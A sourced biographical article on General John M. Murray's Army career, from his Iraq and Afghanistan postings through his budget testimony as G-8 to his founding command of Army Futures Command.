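# General John M. Murray: Army career and first commander of Army Futures Command

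## Training, Iraq and the 3rd Infantry Division, 1982 to 2015

General John M. "Mike" Murray served in the US Army from 1982 to 2022 and was the first commander of Army Futures Command. The Army set up the command in Austin, Texas, in 2018 to run modernization, its term for developing and buying new equipment and reorganizing units to use it. The post made him a four-star general. While in command, he spoke publicly about how much control people should have over weapons that use artificial intelligence. Before that he was an infantryman for more than thirty years, and he spent much of the last twelve either at war in Iraq and Afghanistan or preparing other soldiers to go there. Most of what the Army has published about this period is a record of his postings, which shows his responsibilities but not necessarily his decisions.

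An Army officer starts as a lieutenant and may rise through captain, major, lieutenant colonel and colonel to the four grades of general: brigadier general (one star), major general (two), lieutenant general (three) and general (four). A lieutenant leads a platoon of about 40 soldiers, a captain a company of 100 or more, a lieutenant colonel a battalion of several hundred and a colonel a brigade of several thousand. A major general commands a division of several brigades, and a lieutenant general a corps of several divisions. Officers move back and forth between command posts, where they give orders and answer for the results, and staff posts, where they plan for and advise a commander. Each staff post has a code made up of a letter for the kind of headquarters (S for a battalion or brigade, G for a division or higher, J for several services together, C for several countries together) and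 a number for the subject, such as 1 for personnel and 3 for operations.

### From Ohio to Fort Hood

Murray grew up in Kenton, a small town in Ohio. In 1978 he left for The Ohio State University on a four-year scholarship from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at US universities. "The only thing that kept him in school was ROTC," his mother, a retired schoolteacher, told Thomas (2008) in *"First Team's" newest one-star*. She assumed he would leave the Army after his four years of service.

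He became an Army officer in September 1982 and went to Fort Davis in Panama as a platoon leader. According to *New 3rd ID commander coming from D.C.*, a 2013 profile in the Coastal Courier, a Georgia newspaper, he led a rifle platoon and then a scout platoon, which moves ahead of its battalion to find the enemy. He also attended Ranger School, the Army's hard course in small-unit leadership, in 1982. Another lieutenant there was Robert Abrams, whom he would succeed as commander of a division 31 years later.

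The main record of Murray's next two decades is the U.S. House of Representatives' official biography, *Lieutenant General John M. Murray*, which lists his posts without dates. He commanded C Company of the 1st Battalion, 12th Infantry, at Fort Carson, Colorado. At Fort Hood, Texas, he planned personnel matters for III Corps and was operations officer and then executive officer (second in command) of the 1st Battalion, 5th Cavalry. Despite the inherited "cavalry" name, such battalions are infantry and tank units.

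Murray held an unusual post for an infantryman as head of the Space Control Protection Section at US Space Command, on Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Space control means keeping one's own use of satellites while denying an enemy the use of theirs. That version of Space Command closed in 2002, so he held the job before then.

Murray then returned to the infantry, judging by the order of the list. In Germany he commanded the 1st Battalion, 18th Infantry, and served as operations chief of its parent, the 1st Infantry Division. He also took a master's degree at the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, a year-long school for officers the Army expects to promote to senior posts. In 2003 he arrived at Fort Hood and took command of 3rd Brigade, 1st Cavalry Division. He told Thomas that his years there had been "all about getting Soldiers and units ready to deploy to Iraq".

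### A brigade in Baghdad, 2004 to 2005

Murray served three tours in Iraq, each at a different level. *The U.S. Army and the Battle for Baghdad*, a RAND Corporation history (Johnson, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), divides the American fight for the city into several successive battles. Murray's tours closely match three of them: the period under General George Casey, the troop surge of 2007, and the withdrawal.

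Murray was a commander on his first tour. His division was the heaviest in the Army, and it had to patrol a city. According to The OutPost, an unofficial history of the 1st Cavalry Division, the brigades left most of their tanks behind and took armoured Humvees and Bradleys (tracked vehicles that carry infantry), soldiers practised running checkpoints and patrolling on foot, and leaders down to the rank of sergeant spent months studying Arab language and culture. Johnson and colleagues found that the Army had been neither resourced nor prepared to keep order and restore services, which it had to do after the invasion of 2003.

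3rd Brigade's hardest area to patrol was Haifa Street, in central Baghdad close to the International Zone, the walled district that held the US embassy. More than 100,000 civilians lived in its few blocks of alleys. One of Murray's battalions, the 1st Battalion, 9th Cavalry (1-9 Cavalry), patrolled it from March 2004. That September, soldiers told a Stars and Stripes reporter accompanying the battalion that at first they had walked around giving candy to children. Insurgents then began paying poor families, and a five-hour fight broke out in early May. By August, one platoon sergeant said, his platoon was meeting the enemy on 60 to 70 percent of its missions to the street. Some 60 of the 118 men in one company had qualified for the Purple Heart, the medal for soldiers wounded or killed by enemy action, and three of the battalion's soldiers had died.

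Conditions looked better the following January, at least on the day of one sweep. LeDrew (2005), in *Operation Aimed at Taking Weapons off the Streets in Central Baghdad*, an Army news story, describes the battalion's four-hour operation on 12 January. One company found 35 mortar rounds in the oil pit of a mechanic's shop, and nobody fired a shot. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Thomas MacDonald, estimated that each sweep of this size cut mortar and rocket attacks on the International Zone by 90 percent, but he was assessing his own work, and the story includes no figures to check his estimate against. An Iraqi National Guard battalion had started to take over parts of the sector.

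Murray was responsible for all of this, but MacDonald set the aims of the January sweep and chose its date. Murray himself is mostly a peripheral figure in the sources, as in a photograph by Queen (2005), *Col. John M. Murray Explains the Current Security Situation*, which shows him briefing the ABC television anchor Peter Jennings on his brigade's part in the Iraqi election of 30 January.

The evidence is better for one of Murray's actions before the brigade reached Baghdad. It comes from James Rainey, his executive officer in 3rd Brigade until 17 May 2004, when Rainey took over the 2nd Battalion, 7th Cavalry (2-7 Cavalry). Rainey later followed Murray in two commands, the second of them Army Futures Command. An Army historian interviewed him about the war in April 2006 for the Combat Studies Institute's *Interview with LTC James Rainey*.

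2-7 Cavalry belonged to Murray's brigade but would not fight with him. The 39th Brigade of the Arkansas National Guard had been attached to the division, and the two brigades exchanged battalions. The 39th was light infantry, so it received 2-7, which had Bradleys. The exchange left Murray with one battalion of the division's own infantry, 1-9 Cavalry, to hold Haifa Street. A company of Arkansas guardsmen also fought there, presumably from the battalion he received in return. According to Rainey, Murray saw 2-7 through its training, its rehearsal at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, its equipping and its deployment, rather than keep the best people and the newest equipment for himself, on the principle that if you hand a unit to somebody else "you send them a great unit that's well equipped".

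The battalion then fought in some of the heaviest fighting of the war, at Najaf in the summer of 2004 and at Fallujah in November, where it brought 14 tanks and 30 Bradleys to a Marine regiment. Rainey remembered having everything he needed at Fallujah, including late-model tanks, the Army's best Bradleys and only armoured Humvees.

Rainey's account calls for some caution because he was praising his old boss and was generous to nearly everyone in the division. He gave much of the credit for the equipment to its logistics chief, Lieutenant Colonel Larry Phelps, and for the team spirit to its commander, Major General Peter Chiarelli, as well as to Murray. By the time of Fallujah, Chiarelli, not Murray, was lending out scarce air controllers and an extra company. Still, Rainey had watched the preparation from inside Murray's headquarters, and he brought it up unprompted, twelve years before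 Army Futures Command existed. Witnesses rarely describe a choice Murray made in these years, and this one concerned getting equipment to soldiers he would not command.

### Operations chief and deputy commander, 2006 to 2009

After the brigade came home, Murray moved to III Corps, also at Fort Hood, which was preparing to run the war from day to day. Its headquarters served as Multi-National Corps-Iraq, under Lieutenant General Raymond Odierno, from December 2006 to February 2008, according to the Multi-National Force - Iraq's *MNF-I Commanding General*. Murray was its C-3, or operations chief. The C-3 turns the commander's intentions into orders that set where and when each brigade goes and what support it gets, but does not command the brigades.

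The timing put him in the middle of the surge, the dispatch of extra American brigades in 2007 to regain control of Baghdad and the country around it. When Odierno took over on 14 December 2006, insurgents and death squads were killing 3,000 civilians a month and coalition forces were under more than 1,200 attacks a week, by the count of Kagan and Kagan, in *The Patton of Counterinsurgency*. (The title is a fair guide to their opinion of Odierno.)

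An engineer officer recalled in *Iraq War Pre-Surge* (2025) that he briefed Odierno on housing for the new brigades on 13 January 2007, in one of Saddam Hussein's former palaces, with a "COL Murray" in the room. He did not record a first name, but the rank, place and date fit. Violence fell sharply over the following year. Historians still disagree about why, and it would be a stretch to assign a share of the result to the operations chief.

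Murray returned to the 1st Cavalry Division as deputy commanding general for maneuver, the officer who oversees a division's combat brigades for the commander. He became a brigadier general at Fort Hood on 23 December 2008. His parents attended, and his father pinned the star on a cavalry Stetson. Seven weeks later, the division took charge of Baghdad (Maxwell, 2009, *1st Cavalry Division takes Multi-National Division*).

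The war had changed since Murray commanded a brigade. Under an agreement with Iraq, American combat troops had to leave the cities by the end of June 2009, and much of his work as a deputy commander was with the Iraqis who would replace them. The public record of the tour is mostly photo captions, and Iraqi officers are in most of them. In March he toured a police training centre with its commandant, in a picture released by DVIDS, the military's image service (*"Pegasus" 7 visits al-Furat*, 2009). In July he attended the farewell of the general commanding the 11th Iraqi Army Division (Jester, *Ironhorse bids farewell to Staff Maj. Gen. Mizher Shaher Lateef*, 2009). The next month he and Abud Kanbar Hashim, the Iraqi general responsible for security in Baghdad, watched American troops train Iraqi soldiers and police in skills that included welding armour onto a pickup truck (Soles, *U.S.,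 ISF leaders observe training*, 2009). Murray was still in the post in October, when he was photographed at a howitzer demonstration north of Baghdad (Halleck, *Thunderous welcome*, 2009).

### Lessons and force structure

Murray then held two desk jobs, the first as director of the Joint Center for Operational Analysis in Suffolk, Virginia. The Coastal Courier wrongly placed the centre in Iraq. It gathers evidence from recent operations and works out what the armed forces should learn from them. Murray's official biography puts it under US Joint Forces Command, which closed in August 2011, so he had started there by then. He left for the Pentagon in the spring of 2012.

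*Decade of War*, a report the centre published on 15 June 2012, is the best guide to what it studied. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had wanted to be sure that the military would "actually learn the lessons from the last decade at war" (quoted in the Small Wars Journal's *Analysis of a Decade at War*, 2012). Analysts reviewed 46 studies the centre had made since 2003 and condensed more than 400 findings into eleven themes. According to beSpacific's *Decade of War*, the studies included work on the invasion of Iraq, counterinsurgency in Afghanistan and the Philippines, and disaster relief in Haiti and Pakistan.

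The first theme was that American forces had often not understood the place they were operating in, so their units and methods did not match their goals. A second was that conventional ways of fighting had often failed. Szafranski (2013), in *Decade of War*, was sceptical of the report at first but concluded that its lessons were "straightforward and valuable".

The report is not necessarily a statement of Murray's own views. He had lived through much of what it covers, but he had left the centre by the time it appeared. Its primary author was Larry Lewis, an analyst assigned to the Joint Staff by CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy (CNA, 2017). Some of the 46 studies must date from Murray's time as director, but it is unclear which of them he shaped, if any.

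In May 2012 Murray, by then a major general, became director of Force Management on the Army staff. Congress and the defense secretary decide roughly how many soldiers the Army may have, and Force Management works out how to divide them among units. Its documents set how many brigades, battalions and companies of each kind should exist and how many people and vehicles each may have, and a unit dropped from them is soon disbanded.

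Murray held the job while the Army was shrinking from about 570,000 active-duty soldiers towards 490,000. On 25 June 2013 Odierno, who had become the Army's chief of staff, announced that, as a result, the number of active combat brigades would drop from 45 to 33 and many of the remaining brigades would gain an extra battalion from those that closed. Odierno and his civilian superiors made the decision, but Force Management does the detailed work behind such plans.

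The brigades to be cut included the 2nd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, at Fort Stewart, Georgia. Two weeks earlier, in *General Officer Assignments* (2013), the U.S. Department of Defense had named Murray as the division's next commander.

### The 3rd Infantry Division

Murray took command from Abrams at Fort Stewart on 2 August 2013. Abrams had just returned from a year in charge of southern Afghanistan. In a short speech, Murray warned that the division and the Army would "face some significant challenges in the next few years" (Knitter, 2013, *New commander takes charge of Third ID*). The Bryan County News noted that fourteen unit flags were still in their cases at the ceremony because their units, about 5,000 soldiers, had not yet come home.

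One challenge was carrying out the cuts. By November 2014, according to the Army Times, the 2nd Brigade was due to close in January, and the 4th Brigade was to take over its number. The 3rd Brigade was giving up its tanks to become an infantry brigade. The division was shrinking from four combat brigades to three, with a smaller share of armour.

The remaining brigades also had new work under a programme that paired Army units with particular parts of the world. The 1st Brigade was to spend two years supporting US forces in Europe, the 4th was to turn to Africa after a training rotation in Louisiana, and the 3rd was on call for emergencies in North America. The programme was part of a national plan that Murray inherited, and he probably had little room to change it. His task was to keep units trained while they closed, converted or changed their names.

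In late 2014, about 200 soldiers from Murray's division headquarters left for a year at Bagram Airfield, the main American base in Afghanistan, north of Kabul. About 98 percent of the division stayed in the United States under a deputy, Brigadier General James Blackburn.

NATO's combat mission in Afghanistan was to end on 31 December 2014. The next day a smaller mission, Resolute Support, would begin training and advising Afghan forces, who would do the fighting themselves. The United States would have 9,800 troops in the country. A force that small did not need another division of infantry and tanks, but it did need people to supply it and to ship home the equipment left from thirteen years of war.

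Murray therefore held several posts at once, as deputy commander for support of US Forces-Afghanistan, commander of Joint Task Force-3 (the name his headquarters took in the field) and commander of Bagram itself. His soldiers handled fuel, medical care, communications and supply for American troops across the country and guarded the airfield. They also tracked the people and equipment leaving Afghanistan. As other headquarters closed, Murray's took over some of their work, including some from the command that had run the war in the east.

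He told the Army Times on 3 November that the Army's usual rehearsal for a division headquarters, a large simulated battle, "just didn't fit the mold". Instead, key staff members each flew to Afghanistan up to three times to sit beside the people they would replace.

In the same interview, Murray resisted the idea that he was going there to shut down operations. "The mission is not to get equipment and people out of theater," he said, though he acknowledged that the president's orders required it. He wanted his staff to focus on the advisers in the field, who depended on them for support. The withdrawal made this harder because every truck and mechanic sent home left one fewer to support the advisers who stayed. When he unrolled the division's flag at Bagram on 7 December, he said, "We only have a short year to make a difference" (Wheeler, 2014, *'Marne Division' uncases colors in Afghanistan,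 prepares for Resolute Support mission*).

Murray held the Afghan posts for a little under eight months. On 1 August 2015, Major General Rainey, the former 3rd Brigade executive officer, took over both the division and the Afghan posts at a ceremony in Bagram. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, called it the first division-level change of command held in the country.

*Maj. Gen. James Rainey assumes command of 3ID, U.S. National Support Element* (Villarreal, 2015) records Murray's account of his two years. He mentioned the changes of mission, the team at Bagram, and the ties his headquarters had built with the leaders of the surrounding Parwan province and with the Afghan judicial centre there. He had already been nominated for a third star and was waiting for Senate confirmation before returning to the Pentagon.

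## Deputy Chief of Staff G-8 and selection for the new command, 2015 to 2018

After returning from Bagram, Murray was promoted to lieutenant general and became Deputy Chief of Staff G-8, the general at Army headquarters who matches money to equipment plans. Inside Defense, a trade news service, dates his start to August 2015. The G-8 has to defend the Army's equipment budget in Congress, so transcripts of Murray speaking in his own words exist for these three years. They are a better guide to his views than his written statements, which other generals also signed.

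### From requirement to budget line

Work on a new weapon started with a requirement, the formal statement of what the weapon must do. Specialists at Training and Doctrine Command centres, such as Fort Benning in Georgia, wrote the requirement. It then went to the Army Requirements Oversight Council, where the chief of staff, the Army's senior general, could "lock" it. After that, any change had to go back to him.

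Approving a requirement did not fund it. Murray's staff weighed each requirement against hundreds of other programmes and proposed how much to spend on it in each of the next five years, in a plan called the program objective memorandum. The first year of the plan fed into the president's budget request, and Congress then approved or refused the money. The process took so long that in the spring of 2018 his office was working on a plan that would start in fiscal 2020.

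The assistant secretary of the Army for acquisition, logistics and technology, a civilian, was responsible for spending the money and oversaw the offices that developed and bought equipment. Murray often testified beside that official's military deputy, first Lieutenant General Michael Williamson and later Lieutenant General Paul Ostrowski. When a congressman asked in March 2017 how to speed up contracting, Murray replied that he was not an acquisition or contracting officer, but would "take a swing at that". The exchange is in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Effect of Sequestration and Continuing Resolutions on Army Modernization and Readiness* (2017).

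Urgent needs went through a shorter process in which Murray was more directly involved. A division commander would send a request up the chain of command, and Murray could sign a "directed requirement" for a limited number of the item. In *Ground Force Modernization Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2019* (2019), the House Armed Services Committee's record of an April 2018 hearing, Murray said he had never signed one that specified how to buy the item.

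In one such purchase, the Army bought 295 light trucks for five airborne brigades through an existing Special Operations contract. At that hearing, Representative Salud Carbajal objected that the trucks cost about $270,000 each, twice the price of a typical Humvee. Murray conceded that cheaper vehicles were available but defended the choice as faster, because Special Operations Command had already held the competition and done the testing.

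### The budget argument

Williamson and Murray (2016), in *Fiscal Year 2017 Ground Force Modernization Programs*, presented the Army's case to a House subcommittee on 2 March 2016. The Army requested $15.1 billion for procurement and $7.5 billion for research and development. The total was $1.4 billion less than the year before, according to *Army ‘Can No Longer Afford’ Best Equipment*, a news item from the Association of the United States Army, which supports the Army. A month later, Murray told senators he was "more concerned about the cumulative risk than I am with one budget", the Army Times reported.

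Modernization funding was tight because the Army had to pay its people and would not cut readiness (training and maintenance for units that might have to fight soon). *Army Modernization*, a written statement for the Senate (Murray, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), put about 60 percent of the fiscal 2017 request under manpower and 24 percent under readiness, which left 16 percent for modernization. For the same reason, Murray had warned in 2016 that modernization would "take another hit" if Congress ordered a larger Army without paying for it.

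Congress made this worse in two ways. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped defense spending and backed the caps with automatic cuts, known as sequestration. When Congress failed to agree a budget on time, it passed a continuing resolution, a temporary measure that holds spending near the old level and generally bars new programmes from starting. Murray told the House Armed Services Committee that 47 new programmes were on hold in 2017 for this reason. A new helicopter engine was not affected because work on it had already begun, but a return of the caps could still have hurt it. Murray and Anderson (2017) wrote in *The Effect of Sequestration and Continuing Resolutions on Modernization and Readiness* that the Army's trade-offs reflected "constrained resources, not strategic insight".

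Murray said the Army's modernization funding had halved in eight years, from about $44 billion to $22 billion in 2017 dollars. Lieutenant General H.R. McMaster, who ran the Army's office for future concepts, had cited a 74 percent fall since 2008. The two figures probably use different baselines. Representative Niki Tsongas put modernization funding at $91 billion in 2008, the wartime peak, and a 74 percent fall from that would leave about $24 billion. Murray's figure is the fairer measure if, as seems likely, it excludes most of the wartime buying, which nobody expected to continue indefinitely.

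Murray's best argument was that upgrades took too long. He told the Senate that the Army had stretched out its production lines "to a point of almost being silly". Upgrading the vehicles of one armoured brigade took three years, so five brigades would take fifteen, and by then another upgrade would be ready. The Army could do early design work on a new vehicle in the meantime, but it could not afford to buy one in quantity until the upgrades were finished, and on that schedule they never would be.

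The fiscal 2019 budget request eased the problem. It was 22 percent higher than the previous year's and included enough for one and a half armoured brigades, up from half a brigade. Murray told the House Armed Services Committee that the Army could no longer choose between improving old systems and developing new ones and had to do both. When a congressman asked how it would balance the two, he called that "the fundamental dilemma". If the Army stopped upgrading old vehicles before it had new ones, its soldiers would have to rely on an ageing fleet in the meantime.

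The new vehicle he had in mind was partly robotic. It would carry soldiers but could also go forward empty, for instance into a minefield, and its crew would steer uncrewed vehicles by remote control. He had told senators in 2017 that the Army should eventually stop sending soldiers first into the most dangerous tasks, such as breaching obstacles or entering a room. Price was a problem even for simple machines. He said he "could buy a brand new Mercedes for a lot cheaper" than a robotic cart meant to carry 1,000 pounds of an infantry squad's gear.

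### "Outgunned, outranged, and outdated"

General Daniel Allyn, the Army's vice chief of staff, told Congress in February 2017 that the Army was "outranged, outgunned and outdated". Murray repeated the phrase in March and credited Allyn. Murray and colleagues wrote that the Army was "rapidly reaching a point" where this would be true against its most capable potential enemies. Speaking to both committees, Murray said it was already true, but only of "some very critical" capabilities.

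The written evidence came from a review in which the Army modelled more than 780 programmes in a war against a near-equal enemy, then sorted them by whether to increase, maintain or cut their funding, or drop them altogether. The review found gaps in air defense, electronic warfare, ammunition and several other areas. The most specific figures were for artillery, where the Army could not provide effective fire beyond 40 kilometres with cannon, 84 with rockets and 300 with missiles. The public statement did not include the modelling results or the comparable Russian ranges, so legislators had to take much of the evidence on trust.

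At the House hearing, Don Bacon, a congressman and retired Air Force general, asked Murray about the claim weapon by weapon. Murray's answers supported it for artillery but not for tanks or attack helicopters. Asked whether Russia's latest tank could outgun and outrange the M1 Abrams, he set aside the newest model, which he did not think was in full production, and rated the M1 "very equivalent" to the T-90. He said attack helicopters were probably close to parity too, but the Russians had far more artillery, with longer range than the Army's. A week later he told senators that the Abrams was at parity with several foreign tanks and no longer had overmatch, meaning a clear advantage.

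Tsongas asked what had become of the roughly $500 billion the Army had received for modernization between 2003 and 2011. Murray estimated that most of it had gone to replacing equipment worn out in the wars and to protecting soldiers from roadside bombs with mine-resistant trucks, armor for Humvees and better body armor. He did not think he would have chosen differently, but he admitted that the wars were only part of the explanation. The Army had neglected air defense and long-range artillery partly because it assumed the US Air Force would do both jobs, and the 2012 defense strategy had not anticipated a resurgent Russia. A bigger budget might not have prevented these errors of judgment.

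### The programmes that failed

At the Senate hearing of 22 March 2017, King named three cancelled programmes: the Crusader howitzer, the Comanche helicopter and Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles. He then asked what the Army had learned from spending more than $20 billion on modernization with "no new fighting capability" to show for it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Army Modernization* (2017) records the answers.

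Brigadier General Robert Marion, from the acquisition office, gave two causes. The Army had begun assembling complete systems before their components worked well enough, sometimes knowingly. It had then let designs change during development, as funding and requirements changed. He proposed proving the components first, accepting an "80 percent solution" and letting only the chief of staff change a locked requirement.

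The written statement attributed the Army's preference for upgrades over new designs to "fiscal constraints". In person, Murray told King that failures like these had "driven us almost to the incremental upgrade approach", because the Army was fairly good at upgrading. He gave a light tank for infantry brigades as an example of the new way of working. The Army was asking companies for a chassis and turret that already existed, and the chief of staff had spent six hours with the companies discussing which requirements would be hard to meet.

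The dates also count against a purely financial explanation, because the Army had lost all three programmes by 2009, two years before Congress passed the Budget Control Act. The caps and stopgaps explain why upgrades were slow and new projects waited, but not why the Army entered the lean years with nothing ready to replace vehicles from the 1980s. More money would not have produced a better tank at once, either. Murray said the Abrams was close to the limit of the weight it could bear, and he saw no breakthrough coming that would make a lighter tank possible.

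### A command he had doubted

At the same hearing, Murray gave his first recorded opinion on the kind of organization he would later lead. Senator Tom Cotton asked whether the Army needed a modernization command. Lieutenant General Joseph Anderson, the operations chief, said no, and Murray agreed. Murray feared that such a command would concentrate on 2035 or 2040 and "lose focus on what soldiers need right now". He was "not convinced" that it would solve an identifiable problem, though he did not rule it out.

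Murray and his colleagues had already described a problem with how the Army developed and bought equipment. Training and Doctrine Command wrote requirements, the acquisition office developed and bought the equipment, others tested it, and the G-8 found the money. Anderson complained that the centres writing requirements had become "stovepiped", or isolated from one another. When King asked whether anyone at the table could say that a requirement was impossible to build, Murray replied that in the past the answer would have been no. He was now trying to involve scientists, buyers and testers while requirements were being written, partly to avoid any that would take two years to test. He told the House that a new system usually took more than seven years to go from idea to equipped unit. In March, however, he doubted that a new headquarters was the solution.

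In October 2017 Army leaders announced Army Futures Command, along with eight cross-functional teams. Each small team had a single leader and brought together the people who wrote the requirements for one kind of equipment, bought it, tested it and paid for it. The teams served six priorities: long-range artillery and missiles, combat vehicles, helicopters, the communications network, air and missile defense, and soldiers' personal weapons and gear.

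In *Army Modernization*, Murray, Anderson and colleagues (2018) explained the decision to the Senate the following February. They wrote that "past ways of thinking, organizing, and executing" had prevented the Army from keeping pace with technology and its rivals, and that a task force was working out how to bring modernization under one command. They wanted a single chain of command, leaders accountable for results, and earlier testing so that bad ideas would fail before they became expensive.

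In their statement, two of the generals who had argued against a modernization command eleven months earlier argued for one, without mentioning the change. They may have sincerely changed their minds, or they may have been supporting a decision their superiors had made. Thompson (2021), in *Gen. Murray, commanding general of AFC, retires after nearly 40 years*, an Army article, credits Murray with "a vital role in conceptualizing" the command. If he played such a role, it was probably after March 2017.

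By April 2018, Murray was looking for money for the new command, which had no line of its own in the fiscal 2019 budget because the Army had announced it too late. When a congressman asked whether the Army would take funds from other accounts, Murray said, "We are going to try, sir." He also cited the robotic cart as an example of the faster approach. It had gone from requirement to being ready for soldiers to try in 16 months, including six lost to a continuing resolution, while the normal process could take five years for the requirement alone.

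The Army chose Austin for the headquarters after a search of several cities. In the Army news release *Lt. Gen. John M. Murray promoted to general*, Wagner (2018) attributes the choice to the city's research, technology and "entrepreneurial spirit". The command's spokesman, Colonel Patrick Seiber, said the Army also needed partners in universities and industry. The release does not compare Austin with the cities that lost. The stated reasons fit a complaint King relayed in 2017, that Silicon Valley companies would hardly deal with the Pentagon because its buying process was so slow and cumbersome. The new headquarters went into a University of Texas building downtown, according to AUSA's *Murray Picked to Head Army Futures Command*.

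### Selection

McBride (2018), in *General selected to lead Army Futures Command*, first reported Murray's selection for Inside Defense on 24 May 2018, citing several unnamed sources. Murray's office would not comment. The Senate received his nomination on 16 July. It confirmed him on 20 August, according to Harris (2018) in *Lt. Gen. John Murray Confirmed as First Army Futures Command Chief*. Harris also reported that Murray would take over the Army's laboratories from Bruce Jette, the assistant secretary for acquisition.

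Inside Defense reported that the choice surprised some observers. It named Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, apparently as the man they had expected, but their expectation does not show that the Army seriously considered him.

General Mark Milley, the chief of staff, promoted Murray to four-star general in Austin on 24 August, and Murray became the command's first leader. His wife and daughter helped pin on the new rank, and his parents watched through a phone camera. Mark Esper, the secretary of the Army, said that Murray's experience gave him "the perfect combination of skills" for the job, but Wagner's account does not report which skills he meant. The release points to Murray's work as G-8 and his testimony to Congress. Milley spoke mostly about Murray's family and the odds against any officer reaching four stars, saying Murray had been more likely to become a basketball star with his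 own line of Nike shoes.

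## Running Army Futures Command, 2018 to 2021

On 13 September 2018, three weeks after taking command, Murray testified before a House subcommittee alongside Ryan McCarthy, the under secretary of the Army. Murray said his new headquarters, on the 19th floor of a University of Texas building in Austin, was still bare concrete and overhead water pipes. He meant to keep the staff there below 500, and they would not wear uniforms. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Army Futures Command* (2019), is the fullest account of how the two men expected the command to work.

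McCarthy said that the reorganization had begun about three years earlier with Murray and James Richardson, who was now Murray's deputy. This seems inconsistent with Murray's testimony of March 2017, when he doubted that the Army needed a modernization command, unless McCarthy meant the wider effort to speed up buying. Speaking in Detroit a year later, Murray credited the idea to Milley and Senator John McCain (Wakefield, 2019, *General Murray discusses modernization with American business leadership*). He also said there that about 90 percent of the command's capabilities had previously been scattered across other Army commands.

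### Who could say yes

The command had three main parts, described in *Army Modernization* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Futures and Concepts studied what a future war might look like and what the Army would lack in one. It absorbed a planning centre from Training and Doctrine Command in December 2018. Combat Development looked for ways to fill those gaps and was due to take over the Army's main research and engineering organization from Army Materiel Command. Combat Systems linked the command to the offices that develop and buy equipment. The transferred organizations stayed where they were and changed only their chain of command.

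The buying offices still reported to Bruce Jette, the assistant secretary for acquisition, rather than to Murray. Jette kept the legal authority to approve a programme's passage from one stage of development to the next. His military deputy, Ostrowski, advised Murray but took instructions from Jette. Murray told the subcommittee that he could oversee a piece of equipment throughout its life, but "I don't have authorities across that spectrum". He could fix a faulty requirement or prototype, but had to work through Jette once the Army had decided to build something.

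Madeleine Bordallo, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought this followed the letter of the law but came close to violating its spirit. She feared that a large organization run by generals would gradually become more powerful than the civilians who were supposed to control buying. She also expected it to duplicate the Army staff's work and grow into another bureaucracy, as such commands usually do.

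Murray replied that the bureaucracy already existed. He said four communities had a say in new equipment, and all of them could block it but very few people could approve it. His command would put someone in place with the power to approve it. He described the problem well but overstated how far his command would solve it. The chief of staff still approved requirements and Jette still approved programmes, so Murray's real power was to bring the right people together early and press them to agree. GAO found in January 2019 that the Army had not yet settled how the command would coordinate with Jette's office. It also calculated from an early staffing plan that only about a third of the headquarters staff would work directly on modernization. The rest would be support staff, including lawyers and contracting specialists.

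### Eight teams and 31 programmes

The cross-functional teams reported to Murray through Richardson. A general or senior civilian led each team, and the Army based the teams near existing specialists in their fields.

| Team | Base | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range precision fires | Fort Sill, Oklahoma | Longer-range howitzer; missile with a range of 499 km |
| Next generation combat vehicle | Detroit Arsenal, Michigan | Replacement for the Bradley; light tank; robotic vehicles |
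| Future vertical lift | Redstone Arsenal, Alabama | Scout aircraft; long-range assault aircraft |
| Network | Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland | Tactical communications |
| Positioning, navigation and timing | Redstone Arsenal, Alabama | Navigation under enemy interference |
| Air and missile defense | Fort Sill, Oklahoma | Mobile short-range air defense |
| Soldier lethality | Fort Benning, Georgia | New rifle, automatic rifle and night-vision devices |
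| Synthetic training environment | Orlando, Florida | Training that merges live exercises, simulation and games |

Representative Mike Gallagher pointed out that the Army had picked Austin because it believed that people innovate when they work close together, yet it had spread the teams central to the effort across the country. McCarthy conceded that this could be a concern.

In September 2018, Murray said the teams were responsible for about 21 programmes. A year later they had 31. The secretary and the chief of staff had approved the main requirements for each one. Team directors and programme managers spoke to both men every week so that nobody could add to a requirement unnoticed.

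The teams promised mainly to work faster. Murray wanted a requirement written within 12 months, instead of the three to five years the Army had been taking. His best example was a mobile air-defense system to protect brigades on the move. He said the team wrote its requirement in 90 days and the Army expected to equip four battalions by fiscal 2020, rather than 2025 as first estimated. Team members gave GAO similar examples, including a requirement for soldiers' equipment that took 15 days instead of the expected four months. Army officials could not produce documents to support these claims.

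When Representative Joe Courtney asked what Congress would see in two years, Murray said that a few of the teams' items would be in production and reaching soldiers. He would not promise a new tank, saying "I can't do miracles".

### Failing early and cheaply

Murray explained his approach in an interview with Dilanian and Howard (2019), *Bridging the gap to Army 2028*. When he took the job, people told him he had to change the Army's culture, but the more he thought about it, the more he disagreed. He thought start-up companies and the Army were completely different and that neither should expect to convert the other. He wanted to "build bridges between the two" and use what was best in each.

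The command reached out to private industry partly through the Army Applications Lab, a small office in a downtown Austin building where young companies met investors. It also had the 75th Innovation Command, a unit of reservists who could look for useful technology near their homes and civilian jobs. Both were created because research spending had shifted to industry. By Murray's account, the government had outspent industry on research by about three to one in the 1950s and 1960s, and industry now outspent the government by about six to one. A July 2019 GAO review, *Army Futures Command Should Take Steps to Improve Small Business Engagement*, found that the command was not making full use of the Army's own small-business specialists. The Army agreed to do better, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Army Improve Futures Command's Small Business Engagement*.

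Murray did want to change one part of Army culture, its fear of failure in buying equipment. He thought the Army kept improving a design in search of perfection and never delivered it, when an 80 percent solution that it could upgrade later was probably good enough. He considered failure acceptable if it came early and cheaply, but said the Army had in the past taken too long and spent far too much before deciding that it had failed.

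GAO did not object to the principle, but doubted that the Army would find its failures early enough. It wanted the Army to show that a new technology worked in realistic field conditions before starting to develop a weapon around it. The Army planned to accept a demonstration in a "relevant environment", which could be a very realistic laboratory, and Defense Department policy allowed this. A sensor that worked in the laboratory might then fail in the field after the Army had committed to the whole weapon, when stopping would cost more.

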